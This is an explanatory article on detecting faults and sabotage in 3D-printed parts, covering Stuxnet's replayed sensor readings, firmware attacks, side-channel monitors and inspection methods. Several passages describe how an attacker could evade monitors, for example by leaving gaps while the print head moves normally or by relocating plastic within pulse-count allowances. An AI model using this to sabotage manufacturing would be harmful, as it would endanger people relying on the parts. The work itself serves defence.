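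This can happen without anyone attacking the sensor. A thermistor that has worked loose from a plastic printer's nozzle can read too low, and the controller then overheats the plastic while reporting the target temperature. The drifting scale on the Liverpool liquid pump would have a similar effect on doses.

Accurate sensors can miss defects too. *In-Situ Defect Detection for Laser Powder Bed Fusion with Active Laser Thermography*, by Breese, Becker and colleagues, notes that defects and distortions in metal parts can develop some time after the laser has passed, and that for now a part's quality can be determined only once it is finished.

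### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a well-documented industrial case of false readings. The plant enriched uranium in gas form using fast-spinning centrifuges, and too much gas pressure could damage their rotors. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early version that took over the controllers for the valves and pressure sensors. One controller could serve up to 984 centrifuges. The code cut the plant's own control program off from the real signals and controlled when that program could run.

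*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, describes how the Stuxnet code recorded the plant's readings during normal operation. The code then closed valves that fed gas into the centrifuges and replayed the earlier readings so that operators would not know anything was wrong. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) had already concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that the code's purpose was to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from operators.

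These analyses are good evidence of what the code was built to do, but they do not establish how much damage it did. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The centrifuges often broke anyway. The control screens showed disconnected ones as grey dots, and Langner found two of these dots in an official press photograph from 2008. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said failure rates could reach 10% a year. At that rate, almost two of every 984 centrifuges would fail each week, so the operators had little reason to suspect sabotage when a few more failed.

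A pressure gauge with its own display and no connection to the controllers could have provided a second reading to compare. The buyer of the brackets can make a similar but weaker check by comparing the 200 temperature logs with one another. Real readings vary slightly from one print to the next, so two identical logs would suggest that someone had copied one. Finding none would prove little, because invented noise is easy to add to a copy.

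### Analysis software

Software that interprets measurements can change the reported result without changing the product. The program that Möller and colleagues' agent wrote made two promising mixtures look bad. The opposite mistake could get a bad product accepted. For example, if a plate reader's software uses an old calibration to convert the light absorbed by the dye in each well to a volume, it might report 100 microlitres for wells that contain 90.

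The raw light readings would still be correct, so reanalysing them with separate software and a fresh calibration would expose the error. If someone had altered the raw readings, or the images from an inspection camera, the buyer would have to measure the product again. In a self-driving laboratory, a wrong result can also change later products, because the software uses it to choose the next experiment.

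### A checklist by level

| Level | What can change | What the records then show | Physical trace to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design file | Hidden gaps, wrong dimensions, a poor design | A normal print, with G-code that matches the altered design | Internal cavities, wrong size, sometimes lower weight |
| Slicing and G-code | Build direction, infill, scale, amount of plastic | A matching design file and a normal job log | Direction of the layer lines, sparse interior, wrong size or weight |
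| Firmware | Instructions altered inside the printer | Matching files, with every line acknowledged | Weak regions, poor fit, sometimes no change in size and little in weight |
| Wiring, motors and moving parts | Lost steps, slipping filament, altered signals, blocked tips | Normal positions and quantities, even with approved firmware | Shifted layers, gaps, a light part, a short volume |
| Raw material | Wrong plastic, thin or degraded filament, reused powder, wrong stock solution | The material that someone entered or selected | Wrong density, composition, strength or concentration |
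| Sensor feedback | A false reading that the machine acts on | Readings on target | Pores, weak bonding, wrong dose |
| Analysis software | Calibration, unit conversion, treatment of missing values | A believable but wrong result, perhaps beside a correct raw file | None in the product itself, but a new measurement disagrees |

The buyer can use the last column to see what a planned test would miss. Weighing the brackets would find most cases of slipping filament, for instance, but not the wrong build direction. Loading a bracket until it breaks would show a loss of strength from almost any cause, but this destroys the bracket.

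### Why the check should not depend on motive

Weighing bracket 137 would not show whether dust in the feed gear or something else, such as altered firmware, had made it light. Rais and colleagues altered a printer's firmware so that the feed gear chipped plastic from the filament, which cut the weight of a short length of filament by 15–20% while the printer kept working. A clogged nozzle can cause the same kind of wear by accident.

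In another test, they made the firmware imitate a common printing problem, in which plastic sags between two supports, so that users would waste time adjusting the settings. A buyer who tried to find the cause before deciding whether to accept the parts could be misled in the same way or wait a long time for an answer. The bracket is equally likely to come off the wall whether the gear was dirty or someone tampered with the firmware, so the buyer should set limits on weight, size and strength and reject any bracket outside them.

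The possibility of tampering should still affect how the buyer chooses brackets to measure. Dust in a gear will probably affect a run of brackets from the same printer, so checking every tenth bracket might well find the problem. But Pearce and colleagues warn that altered firmware could act only occasionally, and someone who knew the buyer's pattern could leave every tenth bracket alone. If the buyer picks brackets at random after all the printing is finished, nobody can know in advance which ones will be measured. This takes little extra effort and works for ordinary faults too.

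The cause matters after a rejection, when the buyer has to decide which other brackets to hold back. A dirty gear affects only one printer, but an altered bootloader could affect many more because different printers often use the same one. In that case, the buyer might have to hold back all 200 brackets until someone has examined all eight machines.

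## Monitor the machine while it works

A random sample of brackets can miss a problem that affects only a few of them. Sensors attached to the printers can monitor the printing of all 200. They measure side channels, physical by-products such as sound, vibration or motor current that reveal what a machine is doing. Unlike the log-based detector that Hasan and colleagues built, a microphone connected to a separate computer does not rely on the printer's own records. It can also reveal a problem early enough for someone to stop the print.

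Most of the studies below used desktop printers and tested only a few altered prints, so they show which kinds of change can be detected but not how often a monitor would be wrong in a factory.

### From a good print to an alarm

Many monitors compare the machine's behavior with a golden reference, which is a recording of the machine making a part that later passed thorough testing. The monitor records each later print of the same part, aligns the new recording in time with the reference, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold.

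Belikovetsky, Solewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing*, did this with a mobile phone placed next to a desktop printer. Their program divides the recording into overlapping frames, each 0.75 seconds long, and starts a new frame every 0.1 seconds. It measures the strength of the sound in 50 frequency bands up to 1,000 hertz, then uses a standard compression method, principal component analysis, to reduce the 50 values to three. Each frame of the reference becomes a short list of numbers, a = (a₁, a₂, a₃), and the frame at the same point in the new recording becomes b = (b₁, b₂, b₃). The program compares them using cosine similarity:

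similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the list a treated as an arrow in space, √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²). The similarity is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance. If a is (3, 1, 0) and b is (6, 2, 0), the similarity is 1, because the second sound is stronger but has the same pattern. If b is (0, 1, 3) instead, the similarity is 0.1.

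A slammed door can spoil a few frames of a good print, so the program does not raise an alarm for every low value. It averages the similarity over five-second blocks and looks for a fall of at least 0.4 over four blocks in a row. This prevents some false alarms, but the monitor needs about 20 seconds to react and could miss a brief change.

### Why timing drift causes false alarms

A printer can take slightly different times to carry out the same instruction, a variation researchers call time noise. Suppose a good print runs 0.1% slower than the reference. After 12.5 minutes, the two recordings are 0.75 seconds apart, a full frame in the sound example. By the end of a three-hour bracket, they are almost 11 seconds apart. The monitor would then be comparing different moves and could raise a false alarm.

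Belikovetsky and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they recorded 15 identical cubes being made. Twelve had similarity scores mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. But the recording of at least one good cube started out of sync with the reference and caused a false alarm, even though the two recordings later realigned.

*Trustworthy Cyber Physical Additive Manufacturing with Untrusted Controllers* reports finding no earlier side-channel detector that accounted for time noise. Doing so may greatly improve accuracy. In experiments reported in *Securing Additive Manufacturing Systems from Cyber and Intellectual Property Attacks*, existing detectors had accuracies of 0.50 to 0.88, while one that kept realigning the recordings reached 0.99.

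A delay can also be a sign of tampering, though. If someone adds a move to the G-code, everything after it happens late, and a monitor that shifts the recording to make it fit could remove the best evidence of the change. The monitor should therefore record how far it shifts the recording and treat a sudden jump as suspicious.

### Motor current and sound

Moore, Gatlin and colleagues (2017), in *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing*, used probes that measure the current in a wire without cutting it. They tested a desktop printer, the Printrbot Plus, as it made a small 10-layer cube. The recorder used a signal from the fan control line to detect when the first layer was about to start.

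The researchers recorded at least 10 normal prints for each of the four motors, or 40 prints altogether. They then made small changes to the G-code and recorded each altered version at least three times per motor. They set the alarm threshold 0.1 amps above the highest peak in the normal variation.

| Change to the G-code | X and Y motors (sideways movement) | Z motor (height) | Feed motor |
|---|---|---|---|
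| Add a move | Alarm | Visible, no alarm | Visible, no alarm |
| Delete a move | Alarm | Visible, no alarm | Visible, no alarm |
| Swap neighbouring moves | Alarm | Visible, no alarm | Visible, no alarm |
| Make a move without feeding plastic | No change expected | No change expected | Visible, no alarm |

"Visible" here means that a person could see the change in a graph of the current. No normal print caused an alarm, but the researchers had set the threshold using normal prints of the same cube, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

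The last row is the most worrying for the bracket buyer. A move without plastic leaves a gap, and no motor's recording triggered the alarm. The feed motor's current rises and falls in a regular wave, which in this test was almost half a cycle out of step with the reference before the altered move began. The difference between the two waves was therefore large even during normal operation, which hid the effect of the missing plastic.

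Moore and colleagues suggested comparing the frequencies of the waves instead, since two waves can have the same frequency even when their peaks do not line up. Di Girolamo developed this approach in a Virginia Tech thesis, *Enhancing Power Side-Channel Detection of Attacks to Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2025). By adjusting the analysis settings, he detected "smart void" attacks and changes in the feed rate, which researchers had thought this method could not detect. The 2017 failure on the feed motor was therefore partly due to how the waves were compared, rather than to a limit of the current as a signal. In *Use and Misuse of the Power Side Channel in Additive Manufacturing Security*, Gatlin (2023) also worked on using the current to find where in a print a change occurred and what kind it was. This could help a buyer decide which part of a suspect bracket to examine.

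The sound study had similar strengths and weaknesses. Belikovetsky and colleagues detected the addition or deletion of a single command, and a 1 cm change in the length of a move. Changes of 0.5 cm and 0.2 cm disturbed the recording but did not count as detections. Reordered commands gave a borderline result. The method also detected the altered drone propeller, an encouraging result because the propeller was a realistic part. Slicing the altered design had produced a different sequence of moves, so the sound changed considerably.

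But when the researchers replaced two printing moves with moves of the same speed and length that fed no plastic, the sound still closely matched the reference. Later moves happened at the right time, so the sound did not lose alignment permanently. An attacker who knows this could leave gaps in a part while keeping the head moving normally. According to a comparison of methods in Ahsan and Ahmed's *WattShield*, the sound-based method in the team's later journal article still needed a golden recording.

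### Counting the motor pulses

The circuit board built by Blocklove and colleagues avoids some of this uncertainty by reading the motor pulses directly. It adds pulses in one direction, subtracts those in the other, and sends the running count for each motor to a computer every 0.1 seconds. Counting starts after the head has found its zero point and the first step has begun.

The pulses are exact, but timing noise affects which 0.1-second interval they fall into. In tests of good prints, the running counts differed by less than 5%, so the program allows a 5% difference during the print but requires every total to match exactly at the end.

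Blocklove and colleagues tested eight altered prints that imitated the FLAW3D bootloader attacks. Four reduced the amount of plastic by between 2% and 50%, and four moved plastic from one place to another. The program detected all eight, including the 2% reduction and one other change, both too small to noticeably affect the part's structure. A 2% shortage is within the 5% running allowance, so the final count presumably caught it. In that case, the buyer would learn that the bracket was wrong only after the printer had finished it.

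For one of the relocation attacks, the program found 952 mismatches in 12,416 sets of counts, covering about 21 minutes of printing. The researchers' examples show differences in the X position, not in the feed count, so the program may have detected the attack partly because it changed the timing of the moves. A more careful attacker could try to avoid detection by relocating plastic while keeping the timing and the final total unchanged.

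The board cannot detect changes to the heaters. The researchers also did not use it to detect pulse changes that the board itself can make, because the attack and the defence would have been on the same chip. The eight results are good evidence that pulse counting can detect altered instructions before they reach the motors, but they do not show that the motors moved or that plastic came out.

### Using the G-code as the reference

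A golden recording is practical for 200 identical brackets but expensive for a part printed only once. Several newer systems calculate the expected sensor readings from the G-code, so they can monitor even the first print. Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *Spatiotemporal G-Code Modeling for Secure FDM-based 3D Printing* describes one such system, Sophos, and calls the need to print each object first in a protected environment unsustainable in mass production. That extra print seems even harder to justify for custom parts, because no later copies share its cost.

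Ahsan and Ahmed's WattShield uses one current sensor on the power supply of an Ultimaker 2+ and a separate computer with no network connection to the printer. It first has to separate the heaters' current from the motors' current, because the bed heater can draw 2.2 amps while a motor may change the reading by only 0.01 amps.

The program uses the distance, speed and acceleration in each command to calculate how long the move should take. A classifier takes five current readings at a time and classifies them as nozzle movement, bed movement, a change of command or idling. The researchers trained it on 22,665 samples from various moves, and it classified 97.12% of samples correctly. The monitor raises an alarm if the duration of a move differs from the calculated time by more than 0.025 seconds for the nozzle or 0.015 seconds for the bed.

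The program checks temperature indirectly. Heating the bed from 21°C to 33°C took 60.2 seconds, and from that time the program estimated a final temperature of 32.7°C. It also tracks how often the heaters switch on to maintain the temperature. When altered firmware lowered the nozzle temperature from 200°C to 170°C, the longest interval between activations was almost 44 seconds, above the 25-second threshold.

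WattShield raised alarms for all five kinds of sabotage to the printed part. For four other attacks, such as copying a design or overheating the nozzle, it produced a log that someone had to read to notice the attack. The reported accuracy of about 94–96% for the bed attacks measures how closely the program estimated the altered temperature, not what share of attacks it detected. The researchers set the temperature thresholds using five normal prints, which is too few to estimate a low false alarm rate.

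The method also can't measure how much filament the printer feeds. WattShield did detect an attack that left a print with too little plastic, but that attack worked by doubling the head's speed, and WattShield detected that the moves took less time. Ahsan and Ahmed acknowledge that it would miss a change to the feed alone. It also can't reliably distinguish X movements from Y movements, because the two motors draw similar current, so a slot printed at a slightly wrong angle could take the expected time and pass.

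*BioSaFe* (Ahsan, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used more sensors to monitor a bioprinter, which builds structures from a gel containing living cells. Encoders measure how far the movement motors turn, and other sensors measure nozzle temperature and ultraviolet light. The system also monitors the valves that start and stop the gel and measures the sound of the air filter's fan. It compares all these readings with a verified copy of the G-code.

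The temperature sensor matters because heating the gel from 37°C to 60°C can kill cells without changing the planned shape. The researchers designed six kinds of attack, including overheating, switching between two gels and briefly pausing the flow, and report that BioSaFe detected them. But an operator sets the gel's pressure with a manual knob that the system does not monitor. BioSaFe can detect that a valve opened, but the wrong pressure could still release too much or too little gel.

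Firewall3D, another recent system, compares a 3D printer's motor currents, endstops, temperatures and fans with the G-code. Fabbaloo's *Firewall3D Watches Printer Hardware for Firmware Tampering* (2026) says that the developers detected a wide range of firmware attacks with it, and that it can stop a print when the printer's behaviour looks wrong. Fabbaloo also notes that it is a research prototype, so a buyer could not simply specify it in a purchase order.

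### Choosing which signals to record

In *Multi-Modal Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing*, Yu, Malawade and Al Faruque (2021) put four microphones, three vibration sensors, three magnetic sensors and one current sensor on an Ultimaker 3 printer. Sound and vibration were the best single signals for working out which axis was moving, and each came within 5% of the accuracy of all the sensors combined. Combining sensors may therefore give better results than using one type, but a buyer with a limited budget might gain little for this purpose from the extra sensors.

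Their overall detection accuracy of 98.15% came from an artificial test. The researchers created mismatches by keeping the recordings of normal prints and changing the G-code that the program compared with them, so the printer never made most of the altered parts. They did print an altered gear and an altered wrench, and the system detected both, but the changes to those parts were visible to the naked eye.

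Powder-based printers need different signals because they rely heavily on a laser or another heat source. In *Detecting Part Anomalies Induced by Cyber Attacks on a Powder Bed Fusion*, Kurkowski, Rice and Shenoi (2022) monitored the bed's movement, the laser's firing time and the chamber temperature on a selective laser sintering machine, a type that usually prints in plastic. Their method detected attacks on the parts' mechanical properties without machine learning and took less than three seconds to check each test part.

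Timing how long the laser fires could show that it skipped part of a layer, but might not show that dirt on a window had reduced the power reaching the powder, because the laser could still fire for the right length of time. Moore and colleagues expected monitors for metal printers to need extra instruments for the heat source, such as an infrared camera.

| Signal | Main use | Important things it can miss |
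|---|---|---|
| X and Y motor current | Added, deleted or reordered moves | Too little plastic, wrong temperature |
| Feed motor current | Changes to the commanded feed, with suitable analysis | Filament slipping on the gear |
| Current to the whole printer | Duration of moves, heater activity | Amount of filament, direction of some moves |
| Sound and vibration | Timing and pattern of movement | Normal movement without plastic |
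| Control pulses | Exact number of commanded steps | Missed steps, slipping, heater changes |
| Shaft encoders | How far the motors actually turned | Slipping between a shaft and the filament |
| Separate temperature sensors | Wrong heater or chamber temperature | Wrong shape or amount of material |
| Laser firing time | Missing or extra laser exposure | Wrong power reaching the powder |

### A bracket with 2% less plastic

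Suppose altered firmware reduces the feed by 2% throughout a bracket but leaves all other movements unchanged. The correct print needs 16.6 m of filament. If the feed motor takes 93 steps per millimetre, the expected count is:

16,600 mm × 93 steps/mm = 1,543,800 steps

A 2% cut removes 30,876 of them. Comparing the count with the exact expected total would easily reveal this. A scale might not, because the bracket would weigh about 48.6 g instead of 49.6 g, and normal variation in filament diameter could cause the same difference. For this kind of tampering, monitoring the process can be more sensitive than weighing the product.

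Sensors on the X and Y motors would probably show nothing wrong, because the head would make the same moves at the same times. A sensor on the feed motor could help. With 16 pulses per full step, a typical motor's current completes one cycle every 64 pulses, so the whole bracket should produce about 24,100 cycles. The altered one would produce about 480 fewer. The monitor would also have to account for the times when the motor pulls filament back.

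Bracket 137 has the opposite problem, which can be detected by weighing the bracket but not by counting pulses. Its printer received all 1,543,800 feed pulses, and the X and Y currents are normal, but the filament slipped on the gear. An encoder on the feed motor would also give the expected reading, because the motor turned correctly. To detect the slip during printing, the buyer could ask for a small wheel turned by the filament itself, which would measure less than 16.6 m.

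The pulse counter could also miss plastic that the firmware moved within the bracket. Near the end of the print, a 5% allowance in the running total is about 77,000 pulses, or 2.5 g of plastic. In principle, the firmware could hold back almost that much in a critical corner and add it elsewhere before the final count. Comparing the feed total for each layer would make this harder, because timing noise does not change the number of pulses a layer needs. If the bracket has 200 layers, each needs about 7,700 pulses on average, so even a small shortage in one layer would stand out.

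### Getting a reference the buyer can trust

If the firmware was already altered when someone made the golden recording, every later bracket with the same defect will match it. Moore and colleagues, Belikovetsky and colleagues, and Blocklove and colleagues all propose testing the original part before trusting its recording, even if the test destroys the part. Moore and colleagues also allow tests that could not all be done on one object to be divided among parts from the same recorded group, provided the recordings show that the printer made them in the same way.

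For the 200 brackets, the buyer could record a few prints on each of the eight printers. Someone could then measure those brackets, cut some open and load others until they break. If the brackets pass, their recordings become the references for the remaining prints. A batch of this size can spare a few brackets for testing. The buyer should keep the recordings where the printers' computers cannot change them. The buyer should also limit access to the recordings, because sound and current can reveal the design.

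Using separate sound and motor-current references for each of the eight printers would be safer, since even printers of the same model may differ in wear or have slightly different motors. Replacing a belt or motor could also make an old recording less useful. Pulse counts should transfer more easily between printers with the same settings. Belikovetsky and colleagues suggest comparing references from different sites, which could expose a single compromised machine. But if all eight printers had the same altered bootloader, their recordings could all be wrong in the same way, and the comparison would not reveal it.

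This approach is much harder when an AI system designs a different bracket for every customer. The buyer could order two copies, test one to destruction and compare the recordings of both prints. This doubles the amount of printing, and the buyer can trust the second copy only as far as the sensors can show that both prints were the same. If the sensors cannot detect slipping filament, for instance, a strong first copy is little evidence that the filament didn't slip during the second print.

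A simulated reference avoids the extra print. Blocklove and colleagues say that a simulation of the firmware could provide the expected pulse counts, and WattShield and BioSaFe already calculate expected behaviour from the G-code. The simulation should run on a separate computer, using either a clean copy of the firmware or a model of the machine tested against real prints. *A Physical Hash for Preventing and Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* (2017) proposes linking such expected values to the part itself with a printed QR code.

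Simulation can replace the golden recording for checking whether the printer followed its instructions, at least for signals the model predicts well, such as pulses and move durations. It cannot replace the destructive test, because a weak design printed correctly will still match its simulation. The buyer of a one-off bracket therefore needs someone to check the design's strength separately, slice the approved file on another computer, and use that G-code for both the print and the simulation. The finished bracket still needs inspection for faults the sensors could not detect.

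## Inspect the finished part

Inspectors can examine the finished bracket's weight, shape and interior with instruments separate from the printer. The methods below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and each misses some kinds of defect.

### Weighing

A scale shows how much material a part contains, but not where that material is. The smallest shortage it can reveal usually depends more on how much good parts vary in weight than on the scale's precision. Suppose good brackets average 49.6 g with a standard deviation of 0.3 g, so about two-thirds weigh between 49.3 and 49.9 g.

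A bracket with 2% less plastic is about 1 g too light, which is more than three standard deviations. If the buyer rejects everything below 49.0 g, they will catch about 90% of such brackets and wrongly reject about 2% of good ones. Because filament diameter varies, the buyer should set the limit using good brackets from the same spools.

A small void is a different matter. A cube 4 mm on each side has a volume of 64 cubic millimetres, so the missing plastic weighs:

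0.064 cm³ × 1.24 g/cm³ = 0.079 g

That is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A scale that reads to 0.01 g can measure the difference, but the buyer can't tell it from normal variation between brackets, so a more precise scale would not help.

The void could still matter if it sits in the corner that carries the load. *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Feel No Evil, Print No Evil?* (Bayens, Le and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier experiment in which a tiny void caused a 14% drop in a test bar's yield load, the load at which the bar starts to deform permanently. *Non-Destructive Evaluation of Additively Manufactured Parts via Impedance-Based Monitoring* (Albakri, Sturm and colleagues, 2015) points out that in some printers, unhardened or supporting material often fills a void, so the part may lose strength but almost no weight.

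### Measuring the shape

Calipers measure one distance at a time. A coordinate measuring machine touches the part with a probe at many points, and a structured-light scanner calculates the shape from how a projected pattern bends across the surface. Even cheap calipers resolve a few hundredths of a millimetre, but shrinkage and layer lines often cause larger differences between good desktop prints, so the practical limit for detecting a fault may be nearer 0.2 mm.

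For 200 brackets, the quickest check is probably a metal plate with two pins at the correct spacing. If a bracket's screw holes don't fit over the pins, the buyer can reject it in a few seconds. None of these tools shows the interior. Albakri and colleagues note that scanners and coordinate machines need access to every surface, which a part with internal channels may not allow.

### Vibration and electrical impedance

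Every part vibrates more strongly at certain natural frequencies, which depend on its stiffness and mass. For the simplest case, a mass on a spring, the frequency is:

f = (1 / 2π) × √(k / m)

Here k is the stiffness and m is the mass. Losing 1% of the stiffness lowers the frequency by about 0.5%, and losing 1% of the mass raises it by about the same amount. A void reduces both, so the two effects partly cancel.

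Albakri and colleagues measured these frequencies by gluing a small wafer of piezoelectric ceramic to each part. The wafer flexes when a voltage crosses it, which shakes the part, and the part's resistance to shaking changes the wafer's electrical impedance, or opposition to alternating current. The researchers swept the signal from 10 to 20 kilohertz and compared the resulting curve with the average curve from two good parts. One of their measures of the difference was:

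difference = √Σ[(Z − Z₀)² / Z₀²]

Z is the resistive part of the impedance at one frequency, Z₀ is the average of Z for good parts at that frequency, and the sum runs over all frequencies in the sweep. A sweep can reportedly take less than 30 seconds.

The test parts were plastic blocks 35 mm wide with nine pillars. The method readily detected a pillar widened enough to add 1% to the total mass. It also detected a pillar 1 mm out of place, which a scale would miss. But voids of 8 cubic millimetres, about 0.08% of the part's volume, barely changed the curve, perhaps partly because a gel-like support material filled them and damped the vibration. A part with a void of only 1 cubic millimetre gave a stronger response, but it also had a chipped edge from being dropped.

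Two years later, the same group had more success with nylon beams. In *Internal Porosity Detection in Additively Manufactured Parts via Electromechanical Impedance Measurements*, Tenney, Albakri and colleagues (2017) detected 2 mm cubic voids, the same size as before, in all three defective beams. One void moved a peak from 28.58 to 28.34 kilohertz, a change of less than 1%. Small voids should be easier to find at higher frequencies, but above 40 kilohertz the two good beams no longer matched each other well. The glue, ordinary manufacturing variation or unknown defects could have caused this mismatch.

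Two good beams are also too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Both were included in the reference average, so a third good beam would probably have differed from it more than they did.

The 4 mm void takes up about 0.16% of the bracket's plastic, twice the share that Albakri and colleagues could hardly detect. The buyer should test this method on a few brackets printed with deliberate voids before relying on it. An unusual curve also doesn't show what is wrong or where. In *Inexpensive Verification via Electromechanical Impedance for Additively Manufactured Parts*, Strutner, Tenney and colleagues present the technique as a cheaper alternative to X-ray scanning, but acknowledge that X-rays show a flaw's type and location.

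### Ultrasound

An ultrasound probe sends a short pulse of high-frequency sound into the part. Some of the sound reflects wherever the material changes, such as where plastic meets air, and the delay before the echo gives the depth. Sound travels through solid PLA at very roughly 2,200 metres per second, so an echo from 10 mm down returns after about 9 millionths of a second.

As a rough rule, the wavelength should be smaller than the defect, although Tenney and colleagues found 2 mm voids using vibrations of much longer wavelength. At 5 megahertz, the wavelength in solid PLA is about 0.4 mm, so a 4 mm void should be easy to find in a solid block.

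Printed brackets are seldom solid. If one has a lattice inside, every gap reflects ultrasound, and an extra gap may be impossible to pick out. Albakri and colleagues add that ultrasound has limited penetration, needs access to the part's surfaces and works poorly on rough surfaces, which printed parts usually have. A deliberate defect can also be too small for ultrasonic imaging to detect, according to *Hacked 3D printers could commit industrial sabotage*, a TechCentral.ie news report on research at New York University.

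### X-ray computed tomography

In X-ray computed tomography (CT), a scanner takes X-ray images from many angles, and software combines them into a three-dimensional map of how strongly each point absorbs X-rays. If the small cubes that make up the map, called voxels, are 0.1 mm wide, the 4 mm void fills 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 of them. A defect must usually span a few voxels to stand out from the noise, so the smallest defect detectable in practice would be about 0.3 mm wide.

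The scan is much better than weighing the bracket, but the void stands out only where the design calls for solid plastic. To find it inside a sparse lattice, someone has to compare the scan with one of a good bracket or with the path in the approved G-code. The bracket's plastic alone takes up about 40 million voxels, so software would have to do most of the searching.

CT also gets harder as parts get larger. Bayens and colleagues scanned a part about 30 mm wide with 0.015 mm voxels, which is about 2,000 voxels across. The same number of voxels across a 200 mm part would each be 0.1 mm wide. Thick or dense parts also absorb more X-rays. Albakri and colleagues say this trade-off between depth and resolution can hide tiny pores deep inside a part, and that CT may miss cracks at right angles to the beam. It may also miss layers that touch without bonding, because there is no gap to detect.

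Albakri and colleagues say that inspectors used CT more often than any other method for printed parts, and that NASA had shown it could find deeply embedded defects, but that it is expensive and slow. The buyer of cheap brackets would probably scan only a few, or only those that looked suspicious in another test, and would need to be sure that nobody had altered the images.

### Breaking parts and test specimens

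Loading a bracket until it breaks measures its strength directly, including any weakness from poor bonding or degraded plastic that CT can miss. The more the strength of good parts varies, the larger a loss must be for this test to reveal it, which is why breaking a single bar would have shown little in Rais and colleagues' firmware experiment. The buyer should also load and unload some brackets thousands of times to look for early wear like that of the altered drone propeller.

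| Method | What it responds to | Approximate smallest defect | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Total mass | 1 g in the bracket example | Small voids, plastic in the wrong place |
| Dimensional measurement | Accessible shape | 0.2 mm on a desktop print | The interior |
| Electrical impedance | Stiffness, mass and damping | 1% added mass, or a 2 mm void in one small trial | Type and location of the defect |
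| Ultrasound | Internal boundaries | 0.4 mm in solid plastic at 5 MHz | Lattices, rough or inaccessible surfaces |
| CT | X-ray absorption at each point | 0.3 mm with 0.1 mm voxels | Unbonded layers, some cracks, fine detail in large parts |
| Loading to failure | Strength of the part tested | Depends on normal variation | Slow wear, all the parts left unbroken |

A manufacturer can print a small specimen beside the part and break the specimen instead of the part. This is common in aerospace, where a single part may be too expensive to destroy. In 2015, Albakri and colleagues wrote that quality control for printed parts consisted of breaking such specimens or scanning the parts with expensive radiation-based equipment.

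A specimen is useful only if whatever weakened the part also weakened the specimen, and often it didn't. Suppose the bracket is 60 mm tall, printed in 200 layers of 0.3 mm, and the specimen beside it is 15 mm tall. The printer finishes the specimen after layer 50, so a filament slip at layer 120 can weaken the bracket but not the specimen. A specimen lying flat can't show how well the layers of an upright bracket hold together, and a thin one may cool faster than a thick bracket and bond differently. While the printer is also making the specimen, each layer of the bracket has more time to cool before the next, so a bracket printed beside a specimen may differ slightly from one printed alone.

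Tampering is even harder to catch this way. Altered firmware that removes plastic from one chosen region, as in Rais and colleagues' experiment, could easily leave the specimen unchanged. For knee implants, whose shape varies between patients, Bayens and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the manufacturer occasionally prints a standard implant and inspects it for signs of tampering. But changing only one patient's file would not affect the standard implant.

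A full-height specimen with the same orientation, wall thickness and lattice would represent the bracket better. Each print job needs its own specimen, because one from a single printer shows nothing about the other seven. Since brackets are cheap, the buyer can avoid most of these problems by choosing some real ones after printing to cut up and break.

### Comparing a chip with its design file

Microchips are an extreme case of the same problem, because the company that designs a chip often sends its design files to another company's factory. In 2023, a team led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker tested whether images of a finished chip could reveal changes made there. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team chemically and mechanically exposed the lowest layers of four chips and took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope.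 Software then compared the images with the design files one standard cell at a time. Each chip has hundreds of thousands of these cells, which are small blocks of circuitry that perform logical operations.

Because the team could not alter finished chips, one member, Thorben Moos, changed the design files after the chips were made. The others then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of 40. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. At that scale, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

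The software also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million, or one in 3,000. This is a low false alarm rate, but only about 7% of the flagged cells had changed, so an inspector would have to recheck all of them.

This method uses the design file as its reference, so it does not need a chip already known to be good. But it can't find a mistake in the design itself, and it may miss changes that leave no visible trace, such as a change in the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Exposing the lowest layers also almost certainly ruins the chip, so the images are direct evidence only about the chips the team took apart.

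The bracket buyer could use the same idea without destroying the bracket, by comparing a CT scan of it with the approved design. Checking the internal lattice also requires the G-code, because the design file usually contains only the outer shape.

### Sound, motion and markers

Bayens and colleagues combined inspection with monitoring. They assumed that an attacker could change a part's infill while the controlling computer showed a normal print, and tested three checks that do not rely on that computer or the printer's firmware.

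The first check uses a microphone and software similar to an app that identifies songs. The researchers recorded one good print, cut the recording into pieces of 90 or 120 seconds, and stored each piece as a separate "song". A later print passes if the software recognises its pieces in the right order and with enough matching frequencies.

The second check tracks the nozzle's position with a gyroscope and a distance sensor. For the third, the buyer supplies filament containing a marker, and a printer with two nozzles places it in chosen parts of the object. The markers were either gold nanorods, about 10 nanometres across, or a dye. After printing, a scan shows whether the marked plastic is there.

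For sound and motion, the researchers used a score equal to the chance of ranking a random good print above a random bad one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Check | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Top-hat shape on three printers, 120-second pieces | Scores of at least 0.95 |
| Sound | Rectangular block with many repeated layers | Score as low as 0.78 |
| Sound | Noisy university workshop | Score of about 0.5 |
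| Motion | Single-layer disks, traced without plastic | Score of 1.0 |
| Gold or dye markers | Laser scan of marked and plain disks | 100% classified correctly |
| Steel markers | CT scan of a small knee implant | Steel visible in the planned layer |

The sound results look strong in a quiet room, but the totals count some prints more than once. Each infill pattern had nine good prints and 60 bad ones, and the researchers reached 60 by counting each print as a faulty version of the others. The block scored low because many of its layers used identical instructions, so the software probably confused one part of the recording with another.

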